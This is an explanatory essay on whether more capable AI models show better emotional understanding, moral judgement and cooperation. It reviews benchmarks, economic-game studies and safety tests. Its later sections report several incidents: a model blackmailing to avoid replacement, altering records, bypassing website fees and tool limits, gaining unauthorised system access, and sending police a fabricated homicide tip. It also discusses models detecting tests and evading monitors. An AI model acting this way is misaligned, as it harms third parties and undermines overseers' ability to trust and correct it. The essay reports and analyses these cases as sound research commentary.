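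The comparison makes the models look slightly better than it should, because many of the people were university students. Schlegel and colleagues later gave the tests, two of them in shortened form, to 467 British and American adults, who averaged 62%.

A more serious worry is that the models may have seen the questions before, but memorised answers probably don't explain most of the result. Three of the tests are available in full online. For copyright reasons, Schlegel and colleagues couldn't print the questions about being upset at work, yet the models' lead on that test was 30 points, larger than on any of the three published ones.

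A model could also do well without having seen the exact questions, because its training text includes advice columns, management handbooks and psychology textbooks. These describe thousands of people who lose a job or fall out with a colleague, and explain what they should do. The scoring draws on the same kind of source. In the test about upset colleagues, it follows a theory of conflict management about when to compromise, give way or stand firm, so anyone who had learned the theory would have an advantage.

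This is a good reason not to treat 81% as a measure of how well a model would judge a stranger's emotions, but a weaker reason to conclude that the models understand nothing, since people also learn about emotions from other people's stories.

ChatGPT-4 also wrote 105 test scenarios, and human raters found no close match among the original scenarios for 88% of them. On average, people found its tests about as hard as the originals, but some were much easier or harder. People scored 93% on its version of the Mei Ling test, compared with 69% on the original, and 47% on its version of the test about pairs of emotions, compared with 68% on the original.

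The six models' scores were too close to show much of a trend. ChatGPT-o1, a reasoning model, averaged 84% and the older ChatGPT-4 averaged 79%, but o1 did worse on the test about upset colleagues.

None of these tests measures affective empathy, which means sharing what another person feels. In *Can Large Language Models reason about emotions like humans?*, an article about the study for general readers, the researchers say that models seem well able to understand others' feelings but may remain unable to share them. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, describes research in which both small and large models did well on cognitive empathy but scored below people on affective empathy. Such results are hard to interpret because researchers can judge only by the model's words, and a model can write a warm sentence whether or not it feels anything.

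### Live conversations

Choosing the best of four answers on a test is much easier than helping someone in crisis. In Psychiatric Times' *How Can We Make Supersmart Chatbots More Emotionally Intelligent?* (2026), the psychiatry professors Frances and Ruffalo argue that chatbots excel on the tests but are often inept with vulnerable people. Their main complaint is that chatbots agree too much. Suppose a patient is terrified because she believes her neighbours are poisoning her water. A good therapist would take her terror seriously and gently question the belief, but a chatbot may tell her that both are justified.

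Frances and Ruffalo propose a tougher test, in which experienced therapists would judge replies from chatbots and human clinicians without knowing which were which. They predict that today's chatbots would fail "decisively", but they don't report running the test. Even a clear failure might not come from poor understanding. A model could recognise a patient's delusion and still go along with it because its training had rewarded it for pleasing people.

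*AttuneBench* (Lubrano, Sayed and colleagues, 2026) measured how well models recognize people's emotions in real conversations. Eleven American adults held 200 conversations with chatbots on subjects such as money, friends and politics, and recorded their own emotions as they went. Eleven models, including GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7, then read the conversations and tried to name those emotions. The best model scored 0.28 on a scale from 0 to 1, with partial credit for near misses.

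Nobody knows how well a person would have done at the same task, so it is hard to judge how bad that result is. A small human comparison exists for a different task, predicting which of two replies the participant preferred. Opus 4.7 was right 65% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. Three people who tried it on seven of the conversations were right between 50% and 72% of the time. When models ranked three possible replies, five of the eleven, including Gemini 3.1 Pro, tended very slightly towards the reverse of the participants' own order.

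The models were also worse at following people with mental health diagnoses, which supports Frances and Ruffalo's view. The average emotion score was 0.20 for these participants and 0.31 for the others, and all eleven models scored lower for them. But only five participants had a diagnosis, so the gap may partly reflect how those five express themselves. Lubrano and colleagues also suspect that their checklist of moods suited these participants less well.

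Lubrano and colleagues found little sign of a general ability like *g* behind the models' emotional skills. Opus 4.7 was the best at predicting which replies people preferred but the worst at answering yes-or-no questions about the conversation from the participant's point of view. *Emotional intelligence in large language models is fragmented* (2026) reports that, among nine leading models, those good at perceiving emotions often failed to be consistently empathetic in a conversation.

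This might mean that emotional intelligence doesn't grow as a single ability in machines. But most of these models were already very capable, and comparing only strong models can hide a general factor, just as comparing only Mensa members would hide much of the link between IQ and school marks.

### Harder tests of reading emotions

In *Chiaroscuro for Emotions*, Bommana, Saim and Jiang (2026) used an AI model to help write a test of recognizing how different people feel in the same situation. Each of its 1,000 sentences describes an event that pleases one person and upsets another, without naming either feeling. In one, Maya wins a shop's raffle and takes the prize voucher while Lena, the runner-up, argues with the staff. The right answers are joy for Maya and anger for Lena.

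GPT-5.5 did best of the seven models, scoring 67.3 out of 100 on a measure that counts each emotion equally. The two human annotators scored 93.0, but that score is inflated because the researchers marked them against answers the two had settled together where they disagreed. Before settling those disagreements, they agreed on 84% of the positive emotions and 89% of the negative ones. Even so, they were probably well ahead of GPT-5.5.

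More capable models were hardly any better at this:

| Model | Score |
|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B (9 billion parameters) | 59.9 |
| Qwen3.5-27B (27 billion parameters) | 66.3 |
| Llama 3.3 70B (released December 2024) | 66.3 |
| GPT-5.5 (released April 2026) | 67.3 |

A model's size usually means its number of parameters, the adjustable numbers inside it. Tripling the size raised the smaller Qwen model's score, but GPT-5.5 scored only one point higher than Llama 3.3, which came out sixteen months earlier.

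It would be surprising if GPT-5.5 understood people no better than Llama 3.3 did. Six of the seven models, from five developers, scored between 64 and 68, which suggests that the scores partly reflect how the test separates similar emotions. GPT-5.5 identified only 20% of the cases of joy, and it labelled most of the joy and gratitude it missed as relief. Someone who hears good news after a long wait may well feel all three. It made mistakes about fear much less often, and fear is easier to tell apart from other feelings.

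*PerSo* (2026) tested whether models could infer what people believe, intend and feel when someone is trying to persuade them. The best human participant did slightly better than the models on all three. The models did worst on emotion, scoring from 20.5% to 59% on questions where guessing would give 25%.

### Working out what others believe

The evidence of improvement is clearer for understanding beliefs. To test whether children understand that other people can be wrong, psychologists tell them a story about someone with a false belief. In one version, a girl finds a bag labelled "chocolate" that contains popcorn. A child passes the test by saying that the girl expects chocolate, even though the child knows the bag contains popcorn.

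According to *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026), Michal Kosinski had an assistant write forty new stories of this kind so that no model could have memorised them, and GPT-4 solved about as many as a six-year-old would. The older GPT-3.5 often passed the standard version but failed when Tomer Ullman changed a detail, such as making the bag transparent. The girl can then see the popcorn and won't be fooled by the label, but GPT-3.5 still answered as if she would be.

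Newer models are better at tracking what characters in a story know. *Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot* (2026) cites research on 41 openly available models, in which the larger ones were more sensitive to what the characters knew. *Algorithmic Primitives of Theory of Mind Benchmarks* (2026) reports that leading models now often pass simple tests but still do worse than people on longer ones with more characters and events. Some of the difficulty is in keeping track of what happened in the story. When the researchers had a separate program do this, the models' scores rose substantially.

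Games can test this skill without a story. Sohail, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models*, had people and models play rock-paper-scissors against computer opponents that reasoned to different depths. The simplest opponent didn't reason about the other player. A deeper one predicted the player's next move and chose the move that would beat it. The deepest also accounted for the player's attempts to predict its moves. To win, a player has to reason exactly one step further than the opponent, because someone who thinks three steps ahead of a simple opponent will counter a strategy it isn't using.

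People scored a little worse as their opponents became more sophisticated, while GPT-5 scored better. GPT-5 also beat the human average against every opponent and adjusted more accurately than people did to how deeply each one was reasoning. A DeepSeek model did worse than people overall and fell further behind as the opponents improved.

In a second game, the player is an employee who decides each day whether to work or shirk, while the employer decides whether to inspect. GPT-4.1 shirked about 95% of the time and earned much less than people did. When Sohail and colleagues told it to predict the employer's choice first, it earned about as much as people. GPT-5 did so without that instruction. So GPT-4.1 had some ability to reason about its opponent but didn't use it unless told to, much as some psychopathic offenders seem to empathise only when asked.

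*Language Models Solve a Classic Theory-of-Mind Task* (Sahin, Webb and Frankland, 2026) examined a medium-sized model as it solved story problems about false beliefs. It found components that track when a representation no longer matches the world, and these don't seem to be specific to minds. A photograph of a full biscuit tin, for example, also stops matching the world once someone has eaten the biscuits, and recognising this doesn't require empathy.

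Sahin and colleagues leave open whether the model also has components that deal only with beliefs. But if general-purpose components do much of the processing, that weakens Sutskever's hope that shared circuits might help an AI care about others. A model that handles other people's beliefs partly as it would handle old photographs can predict those people without sharing their feelings.

### Agreement with human moral judgements

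The online Moral Machine experiment collected 40 million decisions from people around the world about whom a self-driving car should spare when it can't avoid killing someone. *Scaling Laws for Moral Machine Judgment in Large Language Models* (Takemoto, 2026) tested 75 versions of language models, with 0.27 billion to about 1,000 billion parameters, on thousands of similar dilemmas.

The dilemmas vary nine factors, such as whether the possible victims are young or old, how many there are and whether they are crossing legally. Takemoto calculated how much each factor changed a model's choices, then measured the distance between these nine numbers and the human ones. Suppose there were only two factors. If being young raised a person's chance of being spared by 60 percentage points in human decisions and 90 in the model's, the gap would be 30. If crossing legally raised it by 30 points in human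 decisions and 70 in the model's, the gap would be 40. The distance would be √(30² + 40²) = 50 points.

Larger models were closer to people. The distance was proportional to size raised to the power −0.10, so a model ten times larger was about 21% closer. At that rate, halving the distance would take a model about a thousand times larger. Size accounted for half of the variation between models. After Takemoto controlled for size, newer models were no closer than older ones, although nearly all of the models came out within two years of each other.

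Reasoning models were also closer to people than ordinary models of the same size, especially among small models. Takemoto's estimates imply that extended reasoning reduced the distance by about 20% for a model with 10 billion parameters but only about 9% for one with 100 billion.

So models' moral judgements do become more like people's as the models become more capable, though slowly. But people can be wrong, so matching them doesn't guarantee good moral judgement. The original participants tended to spare fit people over fat ones and executives over the homeless. A model that valued a homeless man's life as much as an executive's would count as further from human judgement, though many of us would say it was right. A model trained and tested entirely on opinions from a society that kept slaves could match them perfectly and approve of slavery.

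Takemoto says that the models are judged against the participants' preferences, and that most participants were from Western countries. This standard has some value, since most people are right about easy cases, such as whether to save five strangers or one when nothing else is different. But it can't identify a model whose moral judgement is better than ours, because it would count every improvement on our opinions as a mistake. It also can't distinguish a model that has a moral view from one that has only learned what people say.

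### Moral judgement under pressure

Someone who understands why an answer is right should be hard to talk out of it. In *Right or Wrong, Models Comply*, Kim and Flanigan (2026) asked nine models factual and moral questions with two possible answers, then asked again after adding, without giving reasons, that experts or most people favoured one of them. The favoured answer was sometimes the one the test counted as correct and sometimes the other one.

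More capable models were better at resisting misleading pressure on factual questions, but not on moral ones. Kim and Flanigan measured capability by how many factual questions a model got right without pressure. The correlation between capability and giving in to pressure was −0.78 on factual questions and +0.03, practically zero, on moral questions.

| | Gave up a correct answer under misleading pressure | Gave up a wrong answer under helpful pressure |
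|---|---|---|
| Factual questions | 31.8% | 40.2% |
| Moral questions | 37.1% | 36.8% |

Kim and Flanigan conclude that the models can't tell good moral pressure from bad. But the study has a serious weakness, which makes it weaker evidence than it seems against the idea that moral understanding comes with capability. Before any pressure, the models got only 50.3% of the moral questions right, about the same as guessing. If a model's first answers are unrelated to the answer key, we would expect it to keep its "correct" and "wrong" answers equally often under pressure, which matches the equal rates in the bottom row.

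It is also strange that GPT-4o got 85% of the factual questions right but only 49% of the moral ones. The moral questions cover topics like everyday wrongdoing and fairness, on which it would normally agree with people much more often. Something may have gone wrong when the researchers converted the questions into pairs of options.

The correlation of +0.03 is also fragile because it rests on only nine models. The smallest, with one billion parameters, changed only 11.5% of its correct moral answers under pressure, but 68% of its correct factual ones. Without it, the correlation across the other eight is about −0.45, calculated from the rates Kim and Flanigan publish for each model. Eight models are still too few to establish a trend, but the two most capable, GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B, changed their answers under moral pressure only 13% and 10% of the time, respectively.

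More worryingly, asking the models to reason briefly before answering made most of them easier to mislead about morality. GPT-4o gave in 34% of the time instead of 13%. In most of the moral cases that the researchers examined, the model had used the pressure as part of its reasoning and argued for the answer it had been told was popular. Takemoto's reasoning models came closer to human judgement, but they had special training and weren't tested under pressure. Clever people can also find reasons for what their friends already think, so more reasoning doesn't guarantee better moral judgement.

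### Kohlberg's stages

The psychologist Lawrence Kohlberg studied moral development by looking at people's reasons instead of their answers. In his best-known dilemma, a man called Heinz can't afford the drug that would save his dying wife, and has to decide whether to steal it. Kohlberg sorted the reasons people gave into six stages. He thought people pass through the stages in order, though few reach the last.

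In *Reasoning or Rhetoric?*, Kasat, Singh and colleagues (2026) gave 13 models this dilemma and five others. They then had other language models assign a stage to more than 600 responses. The reasons in the table are illustrations, and the figures for people are rough.

| Stage | A typical reason | People | Models |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Avoiding punishment | He shouldn't steal it, because he would go to prison. | 5% | 0% |
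| 2. Self-interest | He should, because he would be miserable without her. | 10% | 1% |
| 3. Other people's expectations | He should, because a good husband would. | 15% | 3% |
| 4. Law and order | He shouldn't, because society depends on people obeying the law. | 50% | 10% |
| 5. Rights and the social contract | He should, because a just law would put her right to live above property. | 15% | 55% |
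| 6. Universal principles | He should, because every life matters, and he ought to do it for a stranger too. | 5% | 31% |

These models' answers rank higher on Kohlberg's stages of moral development than most people's, but Kasat and colleagues don't believe this makes the models wiser. They think training has taught the models to talk like moral philosophers, which they call "moral ventriloquism".

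Capability made only a small difference. Larger models tended to score higher, with a correlation of 0.52, but all the averages fell between 5.0 and 6.0. A model with 8 billion parameters averaged 5.17, higher than one with 32 billion. Kasat and colleagues also compared the stages with eight measures of the models' language, such as sentence length and complexity, and found no reliable link. This is weak evidence that no link exists, because 13 models are far too few to separate eight overlapping measures, and another analysis in the same paper did link more complex sentences to higher stages.

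The ventriloquism theory is plausible. The best-known reasons for and against stealing the drug appear widely online, and the people who rate chatbots' answers probably prefer appeals to human dignity over appeals to avoiding prison. But some of the evidence for the theory is weak. Kasat and colleagues find it suspicious that models don't progress through the stages of moral development as they get larger, but a model trained on a large amount of moral philosophy doesn't need to start, as children do, by reasoning from fear of punishment.

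They also say that the models' responses barely changed from one dilemma to another, and conclude that the models weren't really reasoning about the dilemmas. But only the stage stayed the same. The models nearly always chose to break the rule in the dilemma about stolen food and to keep it in the one about a doctor telling the truth, so they were evidently responding to something in each dilemma.

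Some models gave high-minded reasons and then chose actions that Kasat and colleagues associate with lower stages of Kohlberg's model of moral development. This isn't good evidence that the reasons were empty talk, because Kohlberg's stages don't determine what to do and were never meant to settle whether Heinz should steal the drug. In at least one analysis, Kasat and colleagues treat breaking the rule as the principled choice, but someone can also keep a promise on principle.

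## Do more capable AI models treat others better?

More capable AI models don't consistently treat others better. In economic games, some capable models cooperate most of the time and others hardly ever do, and a newer, stronger model can be more or less cooperative than the one it replaces. Outside games, the newer models from Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, misbehave less often in safety tests than its older ones. But Anthropic has worked hard to reduce misbehavior, and its models have still done things on real websites that they shouldn't have.

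### Reasoning and generosity

Two studies from 2025 suggested that better reasoning makes AI models more selfish. Both tested models on social dilemmas such as the public goods game.

Li and Shirado (2025), in *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models*, had OpenAI's GPT-4o play a single round of a public goods game 100 times. It contributed 96% of the time when it answered straight away, but only 33% when it had to write out 15 steps of reasoning first. Asking it to reflect on its answer and choose again also cut its contributions by more than half.

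They then compared ordinary models with reasoning models, which developers train to work through a problem at length before answering. Each model played each game 100 times. In the simplest game, the player has 100 points and decides how many to give to a partner who has none.

| Ordinary model → reasoning model | Share given to the partner | Cooperated in a prisoner's dilemma | Contributed in a public goods game |
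|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: GPT-4o → o1 | 50% → 42% | 95% → 16% | 96% → 20% |
| Google: Gemini 2.0 Flash → Flash Thinking | 47% → 30% | 96% → 3% | 100% → 2% |
| DeepSeek: V3 → R1 | 49% → 28% | 3% → 0% | 23% → 0% |
| Anthropic: Claude 3.7 Sonnet → with extended thinking | 41% → 32% | 100% → 96% | 99% → 93% |

Reasoning made all four developers' models less generous, but it barely changed how often Claude cooperated in the last two games. Even with extended reasoning, Claude cooperated far more than DeepSeek's V3 did without it. So extended reasoning doesn't necessarily make a model defect.

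The reasoning models weren't more aggressive either. In another game, the player could give up 6 points to take 30 from someone who had robbed a third player. GPT-4o did this 98% of the time and o1 59%. It seems o1 was less willing to give up points for any reason, whether to help or to punish. For DeepSeek and Claude, the effect of reasoning on punishment varied from game to game.

Li and Shirado also put GPT-4o and o1 in groups of four for ten rounds. Groups of only GPT-4o earned 3,932 points on average, and groups of only o1 earned 740. In mixed groups, o1 earned more than its GPT-4o partners by free-riding on their contributions, and GPT-4o gradually contributed less.

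This looks like the opposite of what Proto and colleagues found in people, where better reasoners cooperated more when the same pair kept playing. But those people knew that another round would probably follow, while Li and Shirado told the models only that future interactions were uncertain, which gave the models less reason to cooperate.

In *Corrupted by Reasoning* (Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues, 2025), seven copies of the same model played a public goods game for 15 rounds. In each round, every copy received 20 tokens and joined either a group whose members could pay to reward or fine each other or a group whose members couldn't. Llama-3.3-70B, an ordinary model from Meta, contributed 94% of its tokens, slightly more than people did in the experiment that the researchers adapted. Three other ordinary models contributed between 69% and 74%, and OpenAI's reasoning models contributed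 between 27% and 63%.

The study's title overstates its results. One of the reasoning models, o3-mini, has a setting for how hard it reasons. It contributed 46% of its tokens on low, 55% on medium and 63% on high, though the last figure comes from a single run. If reasoning corrupts models, more of it should have made o3-mini less generous.

Llama's generosity may also be partly due to a mistake. When explaining one decision to contribute all 20 tokens, it wrote that this would increase its own payoff. But with a multiplier of 1.6 and all seven copies in the group, a player who contributes 20 tokens gets back only 20 × 1.6 ÷ 7, or about 4.6. Llama would lose about 15 tokens unless the others rewarded it or followed its example, which it also wrote that it hoped for. A model that cooperates because it has misjudged its own interests will stop when it gets better at arithmetic, without having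 become any less caring.

### Strategic skill and cooperation

*Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026) comes closest to directly testing whether more competent models are also more cooperative. Affonso tested 25 models from seven developers on 38 games, in 51,906 trials. Most games lasted ten rounds, and the models were told this at the start.

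Some of the games measured strategic skill. In one, each player picks a number from 0 to 100, and whoever comes closest to two-thirds of the average wins. If you expect the others to pick at random, your best choice is 33. If you expect them to have worked that out, it's 22, and so on down to 0. Ten other games measured cooperation, including four versions of the prisoner's dilemma and three of the public goods game.

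Models with similar strategic skill cooperated at very different rates, which suggests that cooperativeness doesn't come with competence. Their scores ranged only from 0.62 to 0.85 for coordinating with a partner and from 0.54 to 0.90 for reasoning about what others would do. But their cooperation rates ranged from 1.5% for OpenAI's GPT-5 Nano to 71.5% for Claude Opus 4.6. For comparison, people cooperate about 37% of the time in one-round prisoner's dilemmas.

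This is strong evidence that something other than strategic skill has a large effect on cooperation, but weaker evidence that skill has no effect, because the models didn't differ much in skill. Any link would be hard to see among them, just as the link between IQ and school marks would be hard to see among Mensa members.

GPT-5 Nano also presumably hurt its own score by defecting so often. In the standard version of Affonso's prisoner's dilemma, each player gets 3 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 5 and the other player gets 0. One scripted opponent cooperates first and then copies the other player's last move. Over ten rounds against this opponent, a player who always cooperates earns 30 points, and one who always defects earns 14 (5 in the first round and 1 in each of the other nine). GPT-5 Nano cooperated only 2.1% of the time when the other player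 had just cooperated, compared with 92.8% for Claude Opus 4.6.

### Developer, size and generation

Affonso concludes that a model's developer is a better predictor of its cooperation than its size, generation or reasoning ability, but doesn't test this formally. The published cooperation rates for each model give the claim some support. Anthropic's six models averaged 60%, Google's six 35% and OpenAI's eight 30%. By a rough calculation, the developer accounts for 36% of the variation among these 20 models, compared with about 11% expected by chance.

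That leaves most of the variation within companies. Some of it goes with size, since larger models usually cooperated more than smaller ones from the same generation:

| Model, from smallest to largest | Cooperated, all rounds | Cooperated after the other player had |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 Nano | 15.1% | 35.0% |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 38.5% | 62.9% |
| GPT-4.1 | 53.7% | 72.2% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 39.8% | 68.5% |
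| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 69.0% | 88.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 70.4% | 90.4% |

The last column is the fairer comparison. To save money, Affonso had the larger models play only against scripted opponents, while the smaller ones also played each other and met more defectors. The larger models still come out ahead, which is some evidence for the hopeful view.

The comparison between generations is less encouraging, because newer models didn't consistently cooperate more. Affonso tested several generations of small models from OpenAI and Google against the same set of opponents. OpenAI's "Mini" models cooperated 50.3% of the time in the GPT-4o generation, 38.5% in the next and 6.3% in the GPT-5 generation. The rate for Google's "Flash" models rose from 8.3% to 28.5% and then to 56.8%. Both companies' models became much more capable over this period, so capability can't explain why cooperation fell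 in one family and rose in the other.

Extended reasoning made little difference in these games. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated 39.8% of the time without it and 39.3% with it, and DeepSeek's reasoning model, R1, cooperated slightly more than V3. This differs from Li and Shirado's results, perhaps because a player who thinks through ten rounds will find reasons to cooperate as well as to defect.

How models play the last round hints at why they cooperate. Nobody can retaliate afterwards, so a player who has been cooperating only to keep the other player friendly should stop. Google's Gemini 3 Pro cooperated 54% of the time in the ninth round and never in the tenth and last, so it seems to have cooperated as a means to an end. Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated about as often in the tenth round (57%) as in the ninth (56%), whereas people typically cooperate only 10% to 20% of the time at the end.

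Affonso suggests that Opus may value cooperation for its own sake, but accepts that it may not have thought through what the last round meant. The second explanation is quite plausible. Opus cooperated only 4.5% of the time after the other player had defected, so it was mostly copying its opponent. A player who copies until the end will often cooperate in the last round without any special concern for the other player.

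### How much depends on the game?

Other studies make the effect of size look more erratic. In a tournament described in the forum post *LLMs play prisoner's Dilemma*, more than 100 models played about 10,000 repeated games against each other, and the larger models in a series defected less than the smaller ones. That agrees with Affonso's results. But a study from August 2026, Bin Tareaf (2026), in *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions*, found that the answer could depend on the game. These are the results for four sizes of Qwen3, a family of models from the Chinese company Alibaba:

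| Size, in billions of parameters | Cooperated in a repeated prisoner's dilemma | Contributed in the last round of a public goods game |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0% | 100% |
| 8 | 100% | 100% |
| 14 | 85% | 50% |
| 32 | 95% | 0% |

The largest model looks much kinder than the smallest in the prisoner's dilemma and much more selfish in the public goods game. This may be because a single partner can easily retaliate, while in a group of four it is harder to punish one free-rider by contributing less. But the pattern didn't hold even for Alibaba's previous family of models, Qwen2.5, in which the model with 14 billion parameters contributed 79% in the last round and the one with 7 billion contributed 48%.

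Small changes to the prompt also had large effects. When Bin Tareaf reversed the order of the two options, the 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 model cooperated 58 percentage points less often. Asking the 8-billion-parameter version to reason step by step reduced its cooperation by 99 points. A person who cared about her partner wouldn't stop caring because the options were listed in a different order. All 12 of Bin Tareaf's models were small enough to run on one consumer graphics card, and larger models may well be more consistent.

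Llama-3.3-70B's results show that a single score is not a reliable measure of a model's character. It was the most generous model in the study by Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues, contributing 94% of its tokens. But in Affonso's games it cooperated only 20% of the time, and it cooperated more often after the other player defected than after the other player cooperated.

### Is defecting selfish or just obedient?

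*CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested six models on four social dilemmas, counting Gemini 3 Flash with and without reasoning as two models. In single-round games, the newer models almost always defected, whether they reasoned or not. Only GPT-4o, the oldest, cooperated about half the time, though it usually kept its points in the public goods game.

Tewolde and colleagues had instructed every model to maximise its own points, and in a one-round prisoner's dilemma the way to do that is to defect. The newer models did what they were asked, so their defections don't show that they have worse character than older models, just as bluffing in poker doesn't show that a player is dishonest. GPT-4o sometimes worked out which choice would earn more but then chose at random to stay unpredictable, which looks like a mistake rather than a sign of better values.

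The instruction may have mattered a great deal. Claude Sonnet 4.5 almost always defected in Tewolde's one-round games but cooperated in every opening round of Affonso's. Affonso's games were also longer, so we can't tell how much of the difference came from the instruction. Either way, the same model can look selfish or generous depending on the set-up.

Li and Shirado didn't give their models a goal, and neither did Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues, so obedience is a weaker explanation for defection there. But a prompt that describes a game and counts points still suggests that the player should try to win. Defecting also does no real harm in these experiments, since the points can't buy anything and the other player is often a script or another copy of the same model. Cooperating requires no real sacrifice either, so a high cooperation rate is only weak evidence of kindness. A better test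 would be to ask a model to do something profitable that would hurt a real person, and see whether it refused.

Still, following selfish instructions isn't entirely innocent. Companies are starting to use AI models to buy, sell and negotiate, and many will presumably tell a model to get the best deal it can. A model that shares by default but stops when its owner tells it to will treat other people only as well as its owner wants. Many human sales staff would refuse to cheat a confused pensioner, whatever their manager said. To refuse as they would, a model needs some values of its own, and it doesn't get those from being good at games.

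Tewolde and colleagues also tried changing the rules. The table gives the average result on a scale where 0 means that everyone defects and 1 means that everyone cooperates:

| Rule | Average result |
|---|---|
| One round, no extra rules | 0.07 |
| New partners each round, with a record of everyone's past choices | 0.23 to 0.32 |
| Same partners for many rounds | 0.59 |
| Players can let a mediator choose for them | 0.70 |
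| Players can sign binding contracts to pay each other | 0.80 |

With a mediator, GPT-4o scored 0.24 and Gemini 3 Flash scored about 0.86, so the more capable model was much better at cooperating when the rules rewarded cooperation. The models mostly explained their choices in terms of self-interest. They had become better at achieving their own goals, like the brighter players in Proto and colleagues' experiments. Fox and Shulman warned that this kind of cooperation lasts only while a machine has something to gain from its partners.

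New rules can also make models less cooperative. Fehr and Gächter found that people contributed more when they could fine one another, but when Bin Tareaf gave models the same option, final contributions fell in four of the nine models that could be compared.

### Misconduct in safety tests

Some tests resemble the work people give AI models more closely than games do. The best-known one puts a model in a simulated company and lets it discover that someone plans to replace it. In 2025, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 resorted to blackmail or similar misconduct in up to 96% of the scenarios, according to The Jerusalem Post. In one run, it threatened to reveal a fictional executive's affair.

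Newer models do much better on this test. Gulf News' *Claude blackmail threats linked to 'evil AI' narratives online, Anthropic says* reports that the company believes it has completely removed the behaviour. But a follow-up on Anthropic's research blog describes other misconduct in simulated work, including altering records, hiding a code change and mislabelling a transcript. So passing the blackmail test doesn't show that a model will behave well in other situations.

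With each new model, developers also publish a "system card" that describes how they tested it. *Reckless Agentic Behavior*, a set of notes on the card for Claude Mythos Preview, compares that model with two earlier ones. On one measure of reckless behaviour, Mythos Preview failed 0.8% of the time and Claude Opus 4.5 failed 25.0%. In a harder test, the researchers wrote the beginning of the model's turn for it during a coding session. Mythos Preview then took destructive actions 18% to 25% of the time, compared with 40% to 48% for Claude Opus 4.6.

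These improvements came in a more capable model, but Anthropic was also trying to reduce exactly this kind of behaviour. We therefore can't tell how much of the change came from greater capability.

The models may also have become better at recognising tests. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists as one limitation of its assessment that the company's models may recognise tests more often than the company believes. Models that behave well only when they think they are being tested could produce the same falling failure rates.

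Lower rates of misbehaviour don't guarantee less harm, either. If a new model misbehaves a tenth as often as the old one but people give it a hundred times as much work, there will be ten times as many incidents, and a more capable model can do more damage in each. In Anthropic's automatic monitoring, Mythos Preview tried to get round restrictions in fewer than one in 10,000 responses, but Anthropic still advised early users not to leave it unmonitored.

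### Misconduct on real websites

Several models have also misbehaved outside simulations. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four occasions on which Claude gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. Claude had been told that it was in a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left it online. Anthropic later searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other cases as serious.

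If Claude believed the instructions, we learn little from these incidents about how it would treat people it knew to be real. Similarly, a pilot who crashes a real plane, believing it is a flight simulator, hasn't shown contempt for her passengers. The incidents do give us a reason to label simulations more carefully.

The incidents in Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026) did less damage but are more relevant to how models treat others. Claude exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted sensitive forms on real websites, and bypassed a website's fee or access token requirement to get data. It also used link-shortening services to get around limits on its own web tool. Some of the websites belonged to US federal, state or local government agencies. Anthropic says the cases it has found had minimal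 impact.

In one case, Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, sent a local police department a tip about a homicide. According to IANS's *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites* (2026), it wrote, "I recall seeing someone matching the description in the area." The model had not seen anyone. A false tip like this can waste detectives' time or cast suspicion on an innocent person.

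Nothing in these cases suggests that Claude wanted to hurt anyone. In most of them, it worked around a restriction to finish a task instead of stopping. Better emotional understanding probably wouldn't have helped much, because current models could easily explain why a murdered man's family would be upset by a false lead, or why a website owner wouldn't want visitors to avoid the fee. Claude needed to give those people's interests more weight than finishing the task.

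The October report describes individual cases and doesn't compare rates across generations, so it can't show whether more capable models do this more or less often. Future counts will also be hard to interpret. Anthropic says in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* that it has built a classifier that monitors for attempts to probe or escape a test environment and blocks them before they take effect. This should prevent some harm, but it could reduce the number of incidents without making the models better disposed towards others.

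### METR's review

In its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment (models having goals that differ from what their developers intended) as low, up from very low in February. METR, an organisation that evaluates the abilities and risks of AI models, published its review of that part of the report in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed that the risk was probably low.

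They were much less impressed with the evidence. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk if there were one. Some examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version made them think its monitoring was weaker than outsiders would suppose. Their review was fairly light, since it relied entirely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could also veto publication, although it didn't remove anything.

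Jurkovic and colleagues agreed that the risk was low, mainly because the models weren't yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe. They gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards or its efforts to train good behaviour. By METR's reasoning, the risk will rise as the models improve unless the safeguards and training improve too, whereas people who expect intelligence to make machines kind should expect the risk to fall.

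## Do an AI model's values come from its ability or from its training?

As far as anyone can tell, an AI model's values come mostly from its training. A language model picks up a good deal of human morality from the writing it learns to predict, and further training on a few thousand examples of bad code can undo some of it. More capable models may draw broader lessons from such examples, but the evidence is mixed.

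### Values learned from human writing

Francis Heylighen argues in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* that the orthogonality thesis doesn't apply to language models. These models learn by predicting the next words in billions of documents that people wrote. Most writers want their readers' approval, so they tend to condemn murder and recommend helping people. A model that learns to continue such documents therefore learns what people think is good along with what they think is true. Given the words "Killing innocent people is", it will probably continue with "morally wrong" and almost certainly not with "a type of motor sport".

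Heylighen also argues that no mind could cope with the world without values. A chess player has about 30 possible moves at each turn, and a game lasts about 60 turns, so a game could go roughly 30<sup>60</sup>, or 4 × 10<sup>88</sup>, ways. No machine can examine them all and then pick the best. Real life offers far more possibilities than chess, so a mind needs some idea of what matters before it starts searching through them.

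That seems right, but the values that narrow the search don't have to be kind. Chess programs beat every human without examining every possible game, and some of the best learned which moves deserve attention by playing against themselves, with no goal except winning. A fraudster in a hospital ward also knows what matters to him, such as which patients are alone and who has left a bank card out.

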